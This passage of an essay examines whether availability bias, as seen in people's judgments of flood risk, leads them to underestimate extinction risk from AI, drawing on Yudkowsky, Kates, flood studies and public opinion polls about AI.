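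The New York survey suggests that the two explanations overlap. Homeowners with little education expected less than half as much damage as others whose homes faced similar losses in the model, so social position may affect perception as well as income. Poverty explains less on the Ahr, where many people had chosen to live by the river because they liked it. Dependence on others mattered more for some of those who died. About four-fifths of the dead were 60 or older, and 12 lived in a home in Sinzig for people with disabilities. For people who needed help to leave, survival depended largely on whether the authorities expected the flood and evacuated them in time.

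## The argument from floods to human extinction and AI

Yudkowsky gets from floods to extinction in one sentence. After describing societies that guard against small floods but not large ones, Yudkowsky writes that extinction risks "may tend to be underestimated", since humanity has never met an extinction event. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Most people treat the worst flood they have known as the limit of what a flood can do.
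2. They judge other hazards in the same way, including threats to the whole species.
3. Humanity has never met an extinction event.

Therefore people may tend to underestimate the risk of extinction.

The conclusion is cautious, since "may tend to" allows for people who judge the risk correctly or too high. The third premise must be true as long as anyone is alive to consider it. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Yudkowsky doesn't defend separately. He just generalizes from floods to "risks".

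In a footnote, Yudkowsky adds a possible near miss that Milan Ćirković, who co-edited the book, had pointed out to him. The eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE may have come close to ending the species. Yudkowsky cites genetic evidence that only a few thousand people survived, though other researchers dispute this reading. He notes that the eruption happened before writing, so it is not in historical memory. Kates's managers relied on floods they had lived through, but a community or species can survive a disaster that none of its living members remembers, as happened in the Ahr valley with the flood of 1804. The journalist Bryan Walsh, quoted in Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), similarly says that people who look only at recorded history have a "blind spot" for very rare disasters.

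Moving from floods to extinction also changes the mistake people are supposed to make. Kates's upper bound concerned the size of a loss. The size of the loss in extinction is fixed, so anyone who underestimates the risk must be underestimating its probability. After Hurricane Sandy, New York homeowners tended to underestimate the damage from a flood but overestimate its likelihood, whereas Yudkowsky's argument needs people to underestimate likelihood. He could answer that those homeowners had just been flooded. A better comparison for a disaster nobody has seen is Desert Hot Springs, where floods were rare and most managers thought another one improbable.

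People can also treat the worst past catastrophes of any kind as an upper bound on future ones. By Yudkowsky's figures, the 1918 influenza killed 25 to 50 million people and the Second World War killed 60 million. A government that assumed nothing worse could happen would prepare for another pandemic like that of 1918 and spend little on threats that might kill everyone.

### From extinction to AI

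The flood passage does not mention AI, but Yudkowsky came closer to the subject in his online essays of 2007. In *Availability* he described an "absurdity bias", in which people cannot recall an event that has never happened and so give it a probability of zero. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* he listed things that seem improbable because they are unlike anything familiar, including "machines thinking", eggs that unscramble themselves and dead people who come back to life. He accepted that judging unfamiliar things improbable is often a good rule, since most objects do not fall upwards, but thought the rule had a very poor record in predicting the future. One reader replied that he was looking only at the absurd-sounding things that had come true.

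Rob Bensinger applied both ideas to AI researchers in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023). His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and has never hurt anyone. AlphaGo's record is reassuring about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can) only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Bensinger thought few researchers would defend that assumption, but many acted as if they believed it. If he is right, they judge future AI by past programs, much as Kates's managers judged future floods by past ones.

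He also borrowed Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy lorries. Someone can therefore forecast modest effects from AI and still prepare for large ones, just as the shopkeeper can expect three feet of water and build her shelves at six. One commenter objected that planning for an AI that invents new technologies is like designing a bridge in case it makes the traffic a million times faster. The two sides disagree about how likely extreme capabilities are, which research on flood plains cannot settle.

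### Measuring an underestimate

Floods recur and gauges record them, so researchers can roughly check people's estimates, as Botzen and colleagues did in New York. Nobody has a comparable figure for extinction by AI, so a critic who thinks 1 per cent is too low has to defend a higher number on other grounds.

People can sometimes calculate the chance of an event larger than any on record. A reader of *Availability* argued that past epidemics follow a pattern regular enough to give useful odds for one many times larger than any so far. But a calculation from the Ahr's gauge records alone made the river's 2021 flood look almost impossible. For human extinction from AI, there is no record of smaller extinctions to extrapolate from.

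This difficulty does not affect Bensinger's complaint, which is about inconsistency. He describes researchers who give the worst outcomes a probability of 10 per cent or more but act as if it were close to zero. They may be making a mistake by their own standards, whatever the true risk is.

People may also underestimate the risk of extinction for a reason that does not depend on Kates's claim. Slovic and colleagues report that in a follow-up to the car-diagram experiment, people who saw a diagram with branches missing thought the car less likely to fail at all. Human extinction could happen in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of, so people who consider only a few may estimate too low a total risk. This applies better to extinction in general than to AI, which is now one of the causes people consider.

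### Hazards that are easy to picture

Availability can also make people overestimate a risk. On the page before his conclusion about extinction, Yudkowsky reports that people greatly overestimate rare causes of death. The finding comes from the 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and others asked people about 41 causes of death. In one part, the researchers told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from each of the other 40 causes. In another, participants picked the more common of two causes and said how many times more common it was.

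They usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest people, but they generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought murder killed about as many people as strokes, but strokes killed about 11 times as many. According to a reader's summary under *Availability*, only 57 per cent of the students knew that diseases kill more people than accidents.

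Rarity alone, then, does not make people underestimate a danger. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that newspapers had deaths to report from the rare causes in the study, whereas human extinction has caused none. But the public was also alarmed about a recombinant DNA accident that had not happened, because talk was enough to make it seem more likely.

AI catastrophe is widely discussed, and films have long depicted it. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that people may worry too much about superintelligence because of Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so fear of Skynet may leave too little for climate change. They distinguish extra worry based on new evidence from extra worry caused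 by, say, a well-made film, and they think ChatGPT justified a little of the first kind. But they do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they have no better benchmark for "too much" than Yudkowsky has for "underestimated".

Films could also make people worry less. Yudkowsky suggests that audiences get used to seeing the world saved. He also suspects that people think about very large catastrophes as they would about myths or novels, and so calmly discuss the death of everyone, including their own families. He calls this observation anecdotal, but if it is correct, someone could picture an AI catastrophe in detail and do nothing about it, just as the business people of La Follette lost their sandbags even though they could presumably picture a flood.

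### What survival shows

People can survive a flood that ruins their town and remember it, but nobody would be left to remember human extinction. Humanity's survival so far is therefore little reassurance, because every living species has avoided extinction, however much danger it has been in.

A made-up example shows how much evidence of safety a clean record provides. Imagine 2,000 inhabited planets. Over some period, half of them have a 50 per cent chance of extinction and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. Afterwards, about 500 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safe ones still have inhabitants, and all 1,490 have the same clean record. More of the survivors live on safe planets, so survivors who do not know which kind of planet they are on should lower their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 50 per cent to 500/1,490, or about 34 per cent. Their survival is some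 evidence of safety, but about a third of the surviving planets had faced a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

A longer record is much better evidence, provided the danger stays the same. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a steady 1 per cent chance of wiping them out each century, their chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 3,000, or less than one in a trillion. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly lower than 1 per cent a century. This record provides very little evidence about the risk from AI, which did not exist for nearly all of that time.

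The record of AI accidents is only a few years long. The formula for record floods can be applied to it by taking the four years since the release of ChatGPT as the past and the next 30 as the future. If conditions stay the same, the chance of an AI accident worse than any so far is 30/34, or about 88 per cent. Conditions are changing quickly, so the figure is only an illustration, and it does not measure how much worse the accident would be. It is a reason not to treat the worst AI accident so far as the limit, but it is not a forecast of extinction.

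CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* summarises the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument that an "unavailability heuristic" leads people to neglect very rare catastrophes because they lack examples of them. In his view, the best case for acting in advance is that societies cannot learn from such events by experience. Kreibich and colleagues found that societies often do learn from floods, but human extinction would leave no one to prepare for another disaster.

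### Bias and the size of the risk

The risk of extinction could be small even if people underestimate it. Someone who puts a danger at one in a million when it is one in 100,000 is wrong by a factor of ten, but the danger is still remote. Showing that the risk from AI is large requires evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky gives a similar warning in the section of his chapter headed "A final caution". He tells readers who suspect someone of a psychological error to begin by refuting that person's factual claims. If there are no factual errors, he asks, "then what matters the psychology?" For example, a critic may call a novel about an asteroid strike gloomy, but finding out how often asteroids hit the Earth requires astronomy. In his other example, the writer Joel Garreau seemed to regard slow growth in machine intelligence as a more mature idea than sudden growth. Yudkowsky replied that the speed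 of growth was a technical question that psychology could not answer.

The warning applies to both sides. Someone worried about AI can call a sceptic a prisoner of experience, and the sceptic can reply that films have shaped the other person's fears. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its writer's own biases. The writer's skills in mathematics and computer science already brought money and respect. Only "cosmic significance" seemed left to want, and work on AI risk appeared to offer it. This may be a fair account of one person's motives, but nobody's motives change the probability of a catastrophe.

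### What people say about AI and extinction

Surveys can measure whether people discount the danger from AI, but not whether they are right to. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about it in 2023. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a poll of 1,770 adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in late September.

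| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

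In the two surveys that asked how likely extinction by AI was, 27 per cent and 53 per cent of respondents called it likely. Hardly anyone would have done so if people could not imagine a disaster worse than any they had seen, so the popular version of Kates's claim fails for AI, at least as a claim about people in general.

The four results do not form a trend, because it is easier to agree that AI "could" threaten survival than that it "will" end the human race. YouGov's own comparison over time is more useful. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI, so experience of the technology is unlikely to be the whole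 explanation.

News coverage probably also matters. On 8 September 2026, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. According to SmarterArticles, a safety researcher at a leading AI company also put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Quinnipiac's poll followed warnings of this kind, which could have raised concern without anyone having experienced a catastrophe.

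The evidence better fits Kates's more modest claim, about what people think worth preparing for. In the poll by The Argument, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off the list, and they made up a quarter of all voters. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued, much as Kates did about floods, that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives.

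There are other explanations. A voter may think extinction likely but far off, doubt that any politician can prevent it, or worry about it but rank two other issues higher. Many people do want precautions. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Supporting a rule in a survey costs nothing, so this is weaker evidence of concern than buying insurance, but it suggests that the public has not put the danger out of its mind.

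Someone could sincerely expect AI to destroy humanity and still use it. SmarterArticles sets the 53 per cent who thought that outcome likely beside the 85 per cent of chatbot users who found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. A shopkeeper who raises her shelves against floods protects her own stock, but a person who gives up a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent extinction. Continuing to use a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence that someone doubts the danger than leaving the shelves low would be.

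In 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adults chose up to three causes of human extinction they thought most likely, and 55 per cent picked nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. People have seen smaller versions of all three, in Hiroshima, recent heatwaves and Covid-19. Kates's idea would predict more concern about such familiar dangers, but so would the simpler explanation that people know more about them.

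Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they have not experienced extinction either. Bensinger cites a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those who answered, 48 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Only 738 of about 4,271 replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. They may never have had reason to think about the danger, or people who were already worried may have read more about it.

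None of these surveys tests Kates's mechanism for AI. A direct test would vary what people know about past accidents and keep everything else the same. Researchers could tell one group about minor AI failures and another about a serious one, then ask both how bad a future failure could be and what they would give up to prevent it. If Kates's idea applies to AI, the first group should describe a milder worst case. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that there was no experimental literature yet on the psychology of existential risks, and that there should be.

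One experiment in Yudkowsky's chapter comes fairly close, although it concerns an ordinary flood. In 1995 Kamin and Rachlinski gave people the information a city had when it decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, which could block the river and cause a flood. In this group, 76 per cent thought a flood was so unlikely that the city needed no precautions. Another group also learned that the flood had happened, and 57 per cent of them thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. A warning about hindsight made almost no difference. Yudkowsky cites the experiment as evidence of hindsight bias, but it also suggests that people find it much easier to take a disaster seriously once it has happened. But the participants only read about the flood, so the experiment does not show how living through one would have affected their judgment.
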